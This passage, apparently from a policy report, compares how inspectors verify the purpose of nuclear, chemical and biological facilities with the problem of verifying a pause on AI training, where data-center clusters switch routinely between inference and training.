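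The missing two tonnes would not supply an army. The Office of Technology Assessment thought a substantial military capability would take hundreds of tonnes of agent, whereas a few kilograms of plutonium are enough for a nuclear bomb. Inspectors looking for a military program can therefore tolerate much larger errors in a chemical plant's books than in a nuclear plant's, although two tonnes would matter a great deal if the buyer were a terrorist group.

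Inspectors do not draw up a full balance at Schedule 3 sites or general chemical plants. Instead, they spot-check production logs, maintenance records and utility reports to see whether output falls within the range the company declared.

### What a sample can show

Inspectors analyze samples by gas chromatography and mass spectrometry, which a single instrument can combine. The chromatograph vaporizes the sample and sends it through a long, narrow tube coated inside. Some chemicals cling to the coating more than others, so they come out at different times. The spectrometer breaks each chemical's molecules into electrically charged fragments and sorts them by mass. A computer then searches a library for a chemical with the same pattern of fragments and the same travel time. Two chemicals may match on one of these measures but seldom on both.

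Inspectors can carry a portable version into the plant and set its software to report only chemicals on the treaty's lists. This restriction is a form of managed access, which means limiting what inspectors see to protect secrets.

The method can work after production has stopped. Nerve agents break down in water, but some of the breakdown products last for years. Rouhi (1999), in *Analytical credibility*, describes how scientists at Porton Down, the British government's chemical defense laboratory, tested soil from a Kurdish village in northern Iraq four years after a chemical attack. They found a breakdown product of sarin at 6–200 parts per billion. At 6 parts per billion, ten grams of soil would contain 60 billionths of a gram of it. The soil came from the target of an attack, but sarin that leaked from a factory drain would break down in the same way.

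Identifying the source of a breakdown product takes more care. Sarin first loses its fluorine, leaving the chemical that the Porton Down scientists found. That chemical still carries the part of the molecule that came from sarin's particular alcohol. Later it loses that part too, leaving a simple acid that other nerve agents and some flame retardants also produce. An inspector who finds only the acid cannot tell its source. The Office of Technology Assessment concluded that final breakdown products do not necessarily indicate weapons production, but that the whole set associated with a particular production process is a clear signature.

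Impurities can also reveal how a chemical agent was made. The OPCW (2024) describes sulfur mustard samples in which chemists used by-products to confirm that the mustard had been made by an improvised method. This helped investigators work out who had carried out the attack.

In Syria, inspectors used samples to test the government's account of its sites. At a site called al-Sayed, they found traces of sarin's main ingredients in the soil. According to Al-Bab (2020), a website on Middle Eastern politics, Syrian officials first suggested that the traces came from second-hand equipment or truck tires. When the inspectors were not persuaded, the officials said that a secret experiment with a warhead ten years earlier had ended in a large spill. The inspectors found none of these explanations scientifically plausible.

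Iran had also blamed second-hand equipment for the uranium particles in its Tehran workshop, and the evidence mostly supported that explanation, so inspectors have to test such a claim before rejecting it. But in both countries the traces forced the government to account for something it had not declared.

### Multipurpose plants

Many makers of medicines, pesticides and specialty chemicals use batch plants. Workers load a stirred vessel, run the reaction, empty the vessel and repeat. After a few weeks on one product, they may wash out the equipment, reconnect the hoses and make something else. Switching between ordinary products can take days or weeks. An inspector cannot tell by looking at a clean vessel between batches what it held last month.

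Changing to nerve agents would usually take longer. The Office of Technology Assessment found that most commercial pesticide plants lacked the necessary precursors, equipment and safety procedures. But it estimated that an operator would need weeks or months to convert a multipurpose plant that could make phosphorus-based pesticides or flame retardants. It concluded that equipment alone could not reliably distinguish legitimate from illicit production, and that "intent cannot be inferred directly from capability." It was even more pessimistic about biological plants, where vaccine research and weapons research can look alike.

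*The Global Movement and Tracking of Chemical Manufacturing Equipment* (2014), a National Research Council workshop summary, quotes a 2008 speech by the head of the OPCW, who said that some general chemical plants could "easily and quickly" switch to chemical weapons because they had multipurpose equipment and flexible piping. States were then declaring 4,500 to 5,000 general plants a year, and inspectors had visited only about 500. The summary also notes that the nuclear equipment governments track is often highly specialized, while chemical equipment usually is not.

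Civilian plants have also become more like weapons plants. Around 1980, tall ventilation stacks and large air filters helped analysts pick out a weapons plant in satellite photographs. By 1989, according to the Los Angeles Times, stricter health and environmental rules had led ordinary companies to install the same equipment, along with glass-lined vessels and leak-proof pumps. One American official still saw "a discernible difference" between a modern pesticide plant and one designed for weapons, but thought analysts had to judge several indicators together.

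Export controls reflect the same difficulty. The Australia Group, a forum of countries that coordinate their controls on chemical and biological exports, updated its equipment list in March 2026. The *Control List of Dual-Use Chemical Manufacturing Facilities and Equipment* covers corrosion-resistant reaction vessels of 100 to 20,000 liters, multi-walled pipes with leak detectors, and remotely operated filling machines. The group treats all of these as having both civilian and weapons uses, so a supplier who wants to know what such a vessel is for has to ask about the buyer.

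One such feature is weak evidence. Suppose that one plant in a group of 5,000 makes nerve agents, and that a fifth of the innocent plants have corrosion-resistant vessels. An inspector who investigates every plant with these vessels will investigate about 1,000 innocent ones. If a fifth of innocent plants also have special air filters, and a fifth have heavy protective suits, requiring all three features would reduce the number to about 40 (5,000 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2), provided the features occurred independently. The true number would be much higher, because a company that handles something corrosive and toxic is likely to buy all three for the same reason. Indicators add more evidence when they have separate causes, as an alloy vessel and a gun battery do.

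American analysts had such a combination at Rabta, in the Libyan desert. Libya said the plant there, Pharma-150, would make medicines, but US officials said in 1989 that it was about to make mustard gas and possibly sarin. They cited the anti-aircraft missiles around it. William Burns, who directed the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, acknowledged that a chemical plant "can manufacture all kinds of chemicals", but said this would be the most heavily defended pharmaceutical plant in the world. Other sources described Japanese metalworking machinery and the accounts of foreign technicians.

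In 2004 Libya declared that it had made more than 20 tonnes of mustard gas at Rabta, which confirmed what the Americans had claimed. Analysts had identified the plant's purpose mainly from its defenses, its workshop and its workers. The same site was also suitable for civilian production, and Libya later obtained international permission to convert it to make medicines.

### Al-Shifa

Chemical evidence can also fail when only the accuser can check it. On August 20, 1998, the United States fired cruise missiles at the Al-Shifa pharmaceutical plant in Khartoum, Sudan, thirteen days after al-Qaeda bombed two American embassies in East Africa. US officials said a soil sample taken near the plant contained EMPTA, a precursor of VX, but they said little else about the sample and did not publish the analysis. Sudan had not yet joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, so the OPCW had no right to inspect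 the plant.

The owner, Salah Idris, denied that the plant had made or used EMPTA and commissioned his own study. According to Rouhi, European laboratories tested samples from the ruins for EMPTA, its immediate breakdown product EMPA, and 25 pesticides. They found no EMPTA or EMPA in any sample.

A laboratory also added EMPTA to Sudanese soil, and after five days chemists could recover less than 2% of it. The American sample had reportedly waited a month for analysis. If EMPTA kept disappearing at the rate in the test, less than one ten-billionth would remain after 30 days (0.02⁶, or 6.4 × 10⁻¹¹), and a laboratory would have almost no chance of detecting it. But decay can slow down, especially in cold, dry soil, and the United States did not say how it had stored the sample.

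EMPA should last much longer than EMPTA, probably for years. If workers had spilled much EMPTA at the plant, some EMPA should still have been in the ground when Idris's team took its samples. The absence of EMPA is better evidence against such spills than the absence of EMPTA. But Idris had an interest in the result, and a team taking a limited number of samples from a bombed site can miss a contaminated patch.

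Even a correct American result would not have established the plant's purpose. EMPTA in the soil nearby could have come from production, storage or a container that leaked in transit. To show production, investigators would have needed further evidence, such as traces inside the vessels, purchases of the ingredients, or by-products of the process. On the public evidence, the claim that Al-Shifa made EMPTA is unproven, and the later tests count against it.

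A shared sample would have settled at least the narrower dispute over whether the soil contained EMPTA. After the 2017 chemical attack on the Syrian town of Khan Sheikhoun, a Syrian government laboratory and one designated by the OPCW tested portions of the same samples. Al-Bab (2017) reports that their results were broadly the same and that both sides agreed soil from the crater had tested positive for sarin. Who had used the sarin remained in dispute.

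### Strong and weak evidence

The agent itself is the strongest evidence of a plant's purpose, followed by a full set of its breakdown products. Final-stage precursors come next, because they have few innocent uses. Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals are weaker evidence, and an inspector has to compare the quantities on site with the plant's declared business.

Vessels are weak evidence of a plant's purpose, even under the treaty's definitions. The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* separates "specialized" equipment, such as containment enclosures and high-nickel alloy equipment built for a weapons plant, from "standard" equipment that the chemical industry generally uses. But it also counts any equipment in a weapons plant that has touched a warfare agent as specialized. An ordinary steel vessel can therefore become specialized because of what it once held,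 and an inspector may need a sample to find out.

Filling machines are the main exception, because the annex classes any machine for filling chemical weapons as specialized without comparing it to commercial equipment. But an operator can move a filling machine. Noon Post's *Damascus Reopens the Chemical File* (2026) says that OPCW inspectors identified both fixed and mobile mixing and filling equipment in Syria after the country joined the convention in 2013. It also says that, after the fall of Bashar al-Assad's government, visits to 19 sites produced more than 6,000 documents and six samples, one of which contained traces of a nerve agent.

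Inspectors give at least 120 hours' notice before visiting a Schedule 3 site or a general chemical plant, according to India's National Authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention (2024). That is enough time to drive a mobile filling machine away, but contaminated soil can keep traces of the chemicals for years.

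## The case that equipment alone never revealed purpose

An operator can make bomb-grade uranium by feeding enriched uranium back through a cascade built for reactor fuel, and a multipurpose chemical plant can change products between inspections. On one view, these cases are typical and inspectors could never tell a plant's purpose from its equipment alone, so the contrast with data centers is overstated. If so, nuclear and chemical inspection worked for other reasons, which may or may not apply to computing. Five American advisers made much of this argument in 1946, eleven years before the IAEA was founded.

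### The Acheson-Lilienthal report

In January 1946 a State Department committee led by Dean Acheson asked the five to study how the world could keep atomic energy out of weapons. Their chairman, David Lilienthal, ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a government power company. Another member, J. Robert Oppenheimer, had led the laboratory that designed the atomic bomb. After seven weeks, the five concluded unanimously that inspection alone could not provide security if each country ran its own plants. Historians usually call their study, *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*.

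Their first reason was that peaceful and military work are "in much of their course interchangeable and interdependent". An inspector would often have to decide whether lawful work had an unlawful aim. If he could not tell, neighboring countries would have only the owner's word, and fear of a surprise attack would tempt them to start secret programs of their own.

They also doubted that inspectors could keep up with the technology. Every stage from the mine to the weapon would need some control, because no single checkpoint was reliable enough. An agency that only inspected would learn of new methods late, and its staff would not know how to look for a process they had never heard of. To be effective, inspectors would have to understand a plant as well as its operators did.

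The consultants gave even more weight to the human problems. They cited an estimate that a single gaseous diffusion plant, the main type of enrichment plant at the time, would need 300 inspectors, who would have to check people as well as instruments, including where scientists were working. The consultants thought such dreary police work would not attract able people, and that foreigners asking questions throughout a country's industry would cause constant friction. Every question would also imply that the government might be lying.

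They still considered inspection a vital part of any system, but wanted to make it easier. Under their plan, an international authority would own the world's uranium mines, enrichment plants and plutonium-producing reactors, and license safer activities to individual countries. A national enrichment plant would then be illegal whatever its purpose. As they put it, "it is not the motive but the operation which is illegal". Inspectors could therefore identify a violation by finding such a plant, without having to establish what it was for. The authority could also choose plant layouts and separation methods that were easy to audit.

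Governments never created this authority. Instead, the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 let countries run their own enrichment plants and reactors under IAEA inspection, which is close to the arrangement the consultants had rejected. Baker's finding that the strongest form of IAEA inspection had no known major failures suggests that the consultants were too pessimistic, although that system also relies on national intelligence. Their own plan also had a weakness, because it would have leased "denatured" plutonium to countries as a safe material, and plutonium of poor isotopic quality can still explode.

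### Four ways to tell uses apart

The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe (2023) tested a more general version of the argument in *Dual Use Deception*. To learn how the overlap between civilian and military uses affects the chances of arms control, they studied 24 technologies that states have used as weapons, or to carry weapons, since the industrial revolution. They rated each technology's distinguishability as high or low after considering four attributes.

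- **Physical properties** are features such as size, shape and material. A battleship has heavy armor and large guns, which a cargo ship lacks.
- **The development pathway** is the route by which engineers design and produce the technology. If the civilian and military routes overlap, a state can travel most of the way to a weapon under a civilian label. After the First World War, Allied inspectors tried to separate ordinary machinery from machinery for making arms in Germany, where many of the country's 7,000 factories could produce both. One German firm made artillery under cover of railway work.
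- **Deployment patterns** are where and how a state uses the technology. In the early 1960s, the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for its space program and its long-range missiles. By the early 1970s it kept its missiles in underground silos, while its space rockets had grown larger and still left from open launch pads.
- **Speed of conversion** matters because a slow conversion gives other states more time to notice.

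The rocket example shows that a facility's purpose can become easier to identify. In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on missiles and wanted to inspect both missile and space sites, but the Soviet Union refused. Once American analysts could tell missile sites from space sites at a distance, the United States stopped asking for inspections, and the two countries agreed on limits in the 1970s.

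The same enrichment plant can make reactor fuel or bomb material. The CIA noted in 1957 that a country with a large civilian program would need relatively little extra investment to start a weapons program. A 1963 US intelligence estimate described the early stages of a plutonium weapons program as "scarcely distinguishable from a purely peaceful program". By 1968 the State Department expected the countries with the most advanced civilian programs to be the closest to a bomb.

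Vaynman and Volpe also rate chemical technology as hard to distinguish. Sarin and ethylene glycol, a common industrial chemical, are both clear, colorless, odorless liquids, so an observer needs a sample to tell them apart.

But testing a sample does distinguish them, just as a laboratory can distinguish uranium enriched to 4.5% from uranium enriched to 90%. A low rating for distinguishability therefore means that other states need to look closely before they can be confident, not that an inspector inside the plant would learn nothing. Vaynman and Volpe themselves think inspectors can verify the peaceful use of nuclear plants with thorough access and physical safeguards. An American official made the same point about these plants in 1967: "what goes on in those facilities is usually impossible to determine without inspection."

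### Why states accepted nuclear inspection

If the purpose of a nuclear plant is so hard to determine from outside, states had to accept intrusive inspections or do without a verified treaty. Vaynman and Volpe use a second dimension, integration, to explain why states accepted the inspections. Integration is how widely a country's armed forces and civilian economy use a technology, and they judge it by the technology's range of uses and how cheap it is to spread.

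Nuclear technology is expensive, has few uses and is usually separate from other industry, so an inspector in an enrichment plant learns little about a country's tanks, aircraft or factories. West German officials worried in 1967 that the Soviet Union would use inspectors to steal industrial secrets, but they meant nuclear secrets. They also saw a benefit in inspection, because the Soviet Union would have less reason to attack West Germany if it could see that the country was not building a bomb.

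The two dimensions produce four groups. Some technologies moved from one group to another over time, so the 24 technologies make 29 cases.

| | Niche | Widely integrated |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to distinguish** | 2 cases, such as long-range rockets after 1970. The technology put few obstacles in the way of agreement. | 16 cases, such as warships and aircraft. States reached many agreements, with restricted inspections or none. |
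| **Hard to distinguish** | 6 cases, including nuclear and chemical technology. States reached some agreements, which were narrow or had intrusive inspections. | 5 cases, including cyber weapons and recent drones. States reached almost no agreements, and none with verification. |

Vaynman and Volpe call the last group a "dead zone", because states there need close inspection to detect cheating but fear what the inspectors would learn. Space technology entered it in the 1970s. A spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it, and armies had begun to rely on satellites for much of their work. The United States and the Soviet Union tried and failed three times between 1978 and 1989 to agree on limits to anti-satellite weapons. In 1984, the Reagan administration told Congress that inspections could reveal too much. Poor relations during part of this period may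 also have contributed, although the two countries did sign an agreement on missiles in 1979, during the first round of talks.

Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall into the dead zone as well. Military and civilian AI systems will probably look alike from outside, with any evidence of their use hidden in the code, and both armies and businesses will use AI for many other tasks. States will therefore hesitate to let foreigners examine their systems. Vaynman and Volpe suggest that governments instead make rules about harmful behavior, which others can observe, and accept that they could respond only after the harm. This is almost the opposite of the 1946 plan, which would have banned the dangerous equipment before anyone misused it.

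The forecast for AI is less certain than their findings about the past, since AI was not one of the 24 technologies they studied. Their appendix rates semiconductors and high-performance computers as hard to distinguish and widely integrated. But they left such components out partly because states had seen little benefit in limiting them, so the absence of treaties would be weak evidence about whether inspection could work.

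Vaynman and Volpe were also asking whether an AI system is military or civilian, and to answer that, an inspector may have to examine what the system was built to do. An inspector checking a pause on training only needs to know whether the chips are changing a large model's weights, regardless of whether the model belongs to an army or a bank. That may still be hard to establish, but it is not the problem they rated. The security risks of letting inspectors into a data center, however, are directly relevant to their argument.

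### Dimona and Iraq

Two failures of nuclear inspection show what can go wrong when visitors rely on the buildings and equipment their hosts choose to show them.

Between 1961 and 1969, American scientists visited Israel's nuclear complex at Dimona eight times. Israel told them that the reactor was for research and would prepare the country for nuclear power. The teams that visited in 1965, 1966 and 1967 all reported finding no evidence of work on weapons. Yet according to *How Israel Deceived the U.S. and Built the Bomb* (Cohen and Burr, 2025), Israel had finished a large underground plant for extracting plutonium by 1965, began to produce weapons-grade plutonium in 1966 and assembled its first nuclear devices just before the war of June 1967. Israel has never confirmed or denied that it has nuclear weapons.

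The 1965 team correctly reported that the reactor was very well suited to making plutonium, and recommended returning at least once a year. But such a reactor could serve civilian or military purposes, and the team had not seen the plutonium separation plant, which would have changed its conclusion. Other evidence did indicate that the plant existed. An American intelligence report of December 1960 had mentioned one, and in March 1967 sources in Tel Aviv said that one was complete or nearly so. The next team visited about six weeks later and reported that no such plant existed.

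Before the 1965 visit to Dimona, the Americans asked for at least two days on the site, access to operating records and the right to make their own measurements of what the reactor had produced. The Israeli prime minister, Levi Eshkol, refused. *How Israel Built a Nuclear Program Right Under the Americans' Noses* (Cohen and Burr, 2021) recounts that he insisted the team come as invited guests, not as inspectors. The team spent about ten hours at the site and did not see inside every building.

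Nobody accounted for the fuel, either. The director of the complex told the 1965 team that used fuel would probably go back to France. None did, and Israel extracted plutonium from the used fuel about every six months. An inspector with a sealed, complete record of the fuel would have had reason to ask where the used fuel was. Dimona is strong evidence that a guided tour cannot establish a reactor's purpose, but it shows little about what measurements would have achieved.

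In Iraq, the inspectors had more rights, but they missed the secret enrichment work because they never saw the equipment, not because they misread it. Twice a year before the 1991 Gulf War, the IAEA visited the facilities that Iraq had declared at its Tuwaitha research center. *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* (Thorne, 1992) reports that these occupied little more than a quarter of the site. Iraq was working on enrichment in buildings it had not declared, and after the war it admitted to nearly 400 tonnes of natural uranium that it had never reported. *Timeline Iraq* (Baute, 2004) explains that the program stayed hidden for a decade because everyone had treated the IAEA's job as checking what states declared.

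An inspection in May 1991 partly supports both views of equipment. Inspectors went to Tarmiya, where Iraq said it made electrical transformers. They noticed a huge power supply and rows of identical electrical cabinets, which did not fit that explanation, but they could not tell what the site was for. They found out after intelligence agencies supplied more information and veterans of America's wartime bomb project studied the team's photographs. Iraq had been enriching uranium with giant magnets, a method the United States had abandoned decades earlier. The equipment had made the inspectors doubt the declaration at once, but as Barnard and colleagues had warned, people who do not know a process have trouble recognizing it.

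### Biological plants

The purpose of a biological plant is harder to identify from its equipment than that of a nuclear or chemical plant. A fermenter is a tank in which microbes grow under controlled conditions. A company can use one to make a vaccine, and a weapons program can use the same type of tank to grow a disease agent. Defensive and weapons research also look similar, because scientists may need to work with a dangerous microbe to develop a defense against it. Vaynman and Volpe note that a few large weapons programs had clear signatures, such as stockpiles of disease agents and the means to deliver them. But most programs were small, and states hid them within defensive or medical research.

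The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans biological weapons but has no system for checking compliance, partly because the Soviet Union would not have accepted inspections. The Soviet Union then broke the treaty on a large scale, and other countries struggled to detect the violations.

In 1995 the treaty's members began to negotiate a protocol, or additional agreement, to fill the gap. NTI, a security research organization, describes the compromise text that the chairman of the talks proposed in April 2001. Under it, states would declare the facilities they could most easily misuse, inspectors would visit randomly selected sites to check the declarations, and members could request an investigation of suspected weapons work. Whitehair and Brugger report in *BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse Following U.S. Rejection* that the talks broke down that summer after the United States rejected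 the text on July 25.

The chief American negotiator gave the other delegations two main reasons in *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (Mahley, 2001). He said the protocol would not make it easier to verify compliance and would put national security and confidential business information at risk. Vaynman and Volpe describe the same two problems in their account of the dead zone.

Supporters of the protocol thought the first objection set the wrong standard. An article from the Arms Control Association argued that, to the United States, verification meant detecting a violation with high confidence before it became a serious military threat. The protocol was not designed to do that, so the dispute was partly about how much confidence is enough. The collapse shows that an important government rejected the available inspections, but not that inspectors would have found nothing.

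The comparison with chemical weapons also shows a limit of Vaynman and Volpe's theory. They rate modern biotechnology and chemical technology the same, with military and civilian uses that are hard to distinguish, a niche role in the military and widespread use in the civilian economy. Yet the Chemical Weapons Convention has inspections and the biological treaty does not. They explain that by the 1990s the chemical industry was mature and already heavily regulated, and had few secrets that would help a competitor, while biotechnology companies were guarding new discoveries. This is plausible, but it comes from studying the negotiations, and the ratings alone would not have predicted which industry would accept inspectors.

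Inspectors also learn less from measuring microbes than from measuring chemicals. A chemical company needs tonnes of precursor to make tonnes of nerve agent, so its books should show where the precursor went. Because microbes multiply, a weapons program can start with a small vial and grow as much as its tanks will hold. An inspector who weighs every vial in a laboratory therefore still can't be sure that nothing is missing.

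### Accounting for uranium

Material accountancy is possible because uranium cannot multiply. In 1965 Glenn Seaborg, who chaired the US Atomic Energy Commission, proposed a way for the IAEA to inspect the gas centrifuge plants that companies were then developing. Inspectors would have continuous access to the ground around the process buildings and would measure the uranium entering the plant, the product and tails leaving it, and the electricity it used. These measurements would allow them to stay outside the centrifuge halls.

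A plant that supplies one large power reactor might take in about 204 tonnes of natural uranium a year, containing 1,453 kilograms of uranium-235. If the plant makes 20 tonnes of uranium enriched to 4.5% and leaves 0.3% in the tails, about 900 kilograms of the uranium-235 should end up in the product and about 553 kilograms in the tails. If the operator secretly removed enough highly enriched uranium for one bomb, about 25 kilograms of uranium-235, or 1.7% of the total, would be missing. Inspectors could detect this loss without knowing how the operator had arranged the cascades.

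Accountancy becomes less sensitive as a plant grows. In a plant that supplies twenty reactors, the same 25 kilograms would be less than 0.1% of the uranium-235, and small measurement errors could hide it. The balance also covers only the uranium that inspectors know about, so it would still add up if an operator secretly enriched undeclared uranium. Measuring the plant's electricity use could help reveal that it was doing more enrichment work than its declared uranium required, but a small amount of extra work might go unnoticed.

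The IAEA therefore combines accountancy with continuity of knowledge, so that each measurement adds to a history. Without that history, the agency has to start again from whatever the state shows it. In January 2026 the IAEA's methods for measuring uranium still worked, but it could not use them at the affected facilities in Iran without access. It told Iran that unless it received that access and reports on the facilities, it could not conclude that Iran had kept all its declared material in peaceful use.

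Iraq shows the value of repeated access because inspectors lost it for almost four years. After 1991 the IAEA had exceptional powers there, including unannounced inspections of any site, and from August 1994 it kept a permanent team in Baghdad. It assembled what Baute calls a "coherent picture" of the whole program from samples, interviews, purchase records and Iraqi documents. Inspectors left in December 1998 and returned in late 2002. In between, governments tried to judge Iraq's activities from satellite images and defectors' accounts, which Baute considers far from sufficient. After returning, inspectors needed about three months to address most of the concerns, and in March 2003 they reported no evidence that Iraq had revived its program. American investigators later found nothing to contradict them.

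This record supports much of the view that equipment does not reveal purpose. Inspectors did best where they could measure material, return often and compare new results with earlier ones. They did worst at Dimona, where they mostly looked at equipment, and in Iraq before 1991, where they saw only part of the program.

### What the counterpart of uranium would be

The usual contrast with data centers can still hold in a different form, because accountancy and seals depend on a physical substance even if a centrifuge reveals little about its purpose. Barnard and colleagues wrote in 1946 that the control of atomic energy had definable boundaries because uranium was indispensable, and that the problem would be "vastly more difficult" if clay or iron could be used instead.

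Uranium is useful to inspectors because it is scarce, nobody can copy it, and its composition shows how far it has been enriched. Nothing in a data center has all three properties. A model's weights and training data are valuable, but an operator can copy them in minutes, so in this respect they resemble microbes more than uranium.

Accelerators are a better candidate for inspection because nobody can copy them and an inspector can count them. But chips are tools, like centrifuges, so counting them shows only what a facility can do, not its purpose.

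Time on the chips is closer to a material, because the number of chips limits how much of it there is. A cluster of 100,000 accelerators has 876 million chip-hours in a year, and each must go to training, inference, some other task or idleness. Compute accounting would check that the declared computing jobs add up to everything the installed chips did. In the earlier example, such a cluster needed 250,000 seconds to reach a cap of 10²⁵ operations. That is about 6.9 million chip-hours, or 0.8% of the year's total, so the accounts would have to be accurate to better than 1% to expose one undeclared run of that size.

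An operator could also report the correct total of chip-hours but mislabel what they were used for. If he declares uranium enriched to 90% as enriched to 4.5%, an inspector can find out by taking a sample. If he declares a week of training as a week of inference, the chip-hours have already been used, and there is no stock of them to sample.

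## The case that software sets a data center's purpose

Shavit (2023) made an early version of this case in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, which proposes a way to check compliance with rules on large training runs. (Chinchilla is a language model from 2022.) Shavit argued that even if governments knew where the large clusters were, they would see "no easily-observable difference" between training a model to benefit society and training one for crime, because both need the same hardware and differ at most in their code and data.

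Shavit compared data centers to uranium enrichment plants, where the same types of centrifuge can serve civilian or military purposes. But inspectors can sample the gas in an enrichment plant, and a data center has no equivalent material. Iran also reconnected centrifuges at Fordow to change how it used them, whereas a data center's operator may be able to change its use without reconnecting anything.

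Shavit's example compares one kind of training with another. To verify a pause on training, an inspector would have to tell training from inference, which sounds easier. The case that software sets a data center's purpose depends on showing that the same machines often run both, even though the two are different computations that an inspector might expect to find on different machines or in different buildings.

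### How a cluster changes from serving to training

An operator running a chatbot on a hall of 1,000 servers might want 500 of them for training overnight. A program called a scheduler tracks the servers and assigns them jobs. The operator tells it to drain the 500, which means letting them finish their current work without giving them any more. New questions from customers go to the other 500. Most answers take seconds or minutes, so the drained servers are soon idle, and the scheduler shuts down the chatbot software on them.

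Next, the scheduler starts a training job. Each server loads a container image, a package that holds the training program and most of the software it needs, and installs anything missing. The program then reads a checkpoint, a saved copy of a partly trained model, from the storage system. The servers connect over the network, and training continues from where it stopped. In the morning the operator saves a new checkpoint and reverses the process.

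Companies routinely change what the servers in a cluster are doing. A long training run may stop and restart many times because of failures, upgrades or debugging, and developers also run many short test jobs, typically lasting a few hours or less. Because jobs start so often, delays in starting them matter. *BootSeer* (2025) identifies loading the image, installing software and reading the checkpoint as the three main causes of delay in starting a training job, and describes ways to shorten them.

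Training needs more memory than inference, but the operator can provide it by assigning more servers to the job. A model with 100 billion parameters takes up about 200 gigabytes if the software stores each parameter in two bytes, as is common for inference. A common training method needs about 16 bytes per parameter, or 1.6 terabytes, because for each parameter it also stores the latest adjustment, running averages of earlier ones and a more precise copy. A server with eight accelerators might have 640 gigabytes of accelerator memory, so one server could run the model, but training it would normally take at least three. A storage system that delivers 50 gigabytes a second can supply all 1.6 terabytes in about half a minute.

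Nobody has to enter the hall to switch the servers from one job to the other. An inspector who photographed every rack and cable at noon and again at midnight would have two identical sets of pictures. The servers' power use and network traffic would probably differ, but she would need instruments to measure them. The example also assumes that the chips and network suit both jobs, which is truer of some equipment than of other equipment.

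### Switching in practice

In an account reproduced in *DeepSeek-V3 / R1 Reasoning System Overview* (2025), the Chinese AI company DeepSeek describes making this kind of change every day. The company says demand for its models was high during the day and low at night, so it used all of its servers for inference at busy times and moved some of them to research and training at night. In the 24 hours to noon on February 28, 2025, its two main models occupied an average of about 227 servers with eight Nvidia H800 GPUs each, or roughly 1,800 GPUs. DeepSeek also used the same number formats for inference as for training, so an inspector who could see the precision of the chips' calculations would have learned little about which task they were running.

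An inspector's report at noon on how this cluster is used could be out of date by midnight, even if DeepSeek hid nothing. But the account does not show that the company trained its largest models at night, because "research and training" could also mean many small experiments.

In reinforcement learning, the same chips can switch every few minutes between running the model's attempts at a task, which is inference, and updating its weights. *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a run in which 16 servers with 128 GPUs did both. The model made ten attempts at each programming problem. The same servers then updated its weights two to eight times and started the next round with the new weights.

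In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) combine the two more closely. They trained a model with 120 billion parameters to work as a team of agents, copies of the model that carry out long tasks and send each other messages. Most reinforcement learning systems keep one copy of the weights for inference and another for training, even when the two take turns on the same chips. Zarov and colleagues keep a single copy, and every GPU alternates between inference and training. During inference, the GPU's memory holds intermediate results for the text the model is writing, while the extra numbers needed for training stay in the server's ordinary memory. To switch to training, the software moves the unfinished text to ordinary memory and frees the space. It doesn't have to load another program or set of weights.

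*CTRL* (2026) reports that when all the GPUs took turns, switching took up between 1% and 21% of each round of attempts and updates, with the largest share when the rounds were short.

GPUs in the same server can also switch between inference and training at different times. In a run on eight GPUs that *TIDE* (2026) describes, most attempts finished early, but a few ran long and left GPUs idle. The software moved the unfinished attempts onto fewer GPUs after 249, 271 and 341 seconds, and began training on the freed GPUs while the others continued inference. Idle time fell from 20.8% to 3.2% of the total.

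Developers do this to save money. *Agent Lightning v1.0* (2026) explains that keeping separate GPUs for attempts and updates takes more GPUs overall, which is a problem for smaller teams. Because moving idle chips to another job makes business sense, a change of use is much weaker evidence than the early removal of fuel from a reactor, which costs the operator money.

These examples show that switching is technically routine, but only on a modest scale. None involves a cluster of 100,000 accelerators that serves customers one day and trains a frontier model the next. Rapid switching would help an inspector who could recognize a weight update, because a cluster that updates a model every few minutes would do so during any visit. DeepSeek's daily schedule would be harder for her, because she could spend a whole afternoon there and find only inference.

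### Inference that belongs to training

Inspectors enforcing a pause on training would need to distinguish training from inference, but reinforcement learning uses inference as part of training. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a system that used up to 1,920 GPUs to update a model's weights and up to 8,576 for inference. The system processed more than 80 million attempts. At those maximum sizes, about 82% of the GPUs were doing inference, but all of them were being used to train the model.

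An inspector who saw only the larger group would find a model with fixed weights responding to prompts, as a chatbot does for customers. The software might look familiar too. The training run in *INTELLECT-3* (2025) used standard inference servers that accept requests in the same format as OpenAI's commercial service, with one command added to load the latest weights and another to restore the original ones. An inspector with access to the software might notice these commands, but a company serving customers also has to replace its models from time to time.

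The inference can even take place on another continent. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a coding model whose developers worked with an outside company, Fireworks AI, to run the inference for its training on clusters in the United States and Europe. These clusters needed no direct connection to the one that updated the weights. After each update, that cluster uploaded the changes to online storage, and the others downloaded them. The model had about a trillion parameters, but the compressed changes came to only a few gigabytes. An inspector at one of the inference clusters could have correctly reported that no chip there was calculating new weights and still missed that the cluster was part of a training run.

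Some developers give each server a fixed role for the length of a training run. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a single cluster in which a small group of servers updated the weights and a larger group made the attempts throughout the run. The developers set this division when they launched the run and could choose a different one for the next, so an inspector's map of which servers did what would be reliable only until the next run began.

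Negotiators could avoid some of these problems by counting any inference that contributes to training as training, but the inspector would then have to find out where the model's answers went. When a model solves a mathematics problem for a student, it is serving a customer, but the company could also save the solution and train a model on it. The chips do the same work in both cases, and the company may not decide to use the solution for training until months later.

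The *Inference Scaling and AI Governance Technical Report* similarly distinguishes inference for outside users from inference within a training program. It considers whether the second kind could lead to a form of recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI. Developers would use a lot of computing to get good answers from a model, train the model to produce answers of that quality quickly, and then repeat the process with the improved model. During a pause on training, a company could generate the answers and store them until the pause ended. An inspector would correctly find that nobody had changed any weights, even though the company had prepared part of its next training run.

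A company can also use inference to do research. Its AI agents may write training programs, design experiments and analyze the results while their own weights stay fixed. A pause that allowed unlimited inference would therefore stop companies from training new models but not from working out how to train them better.

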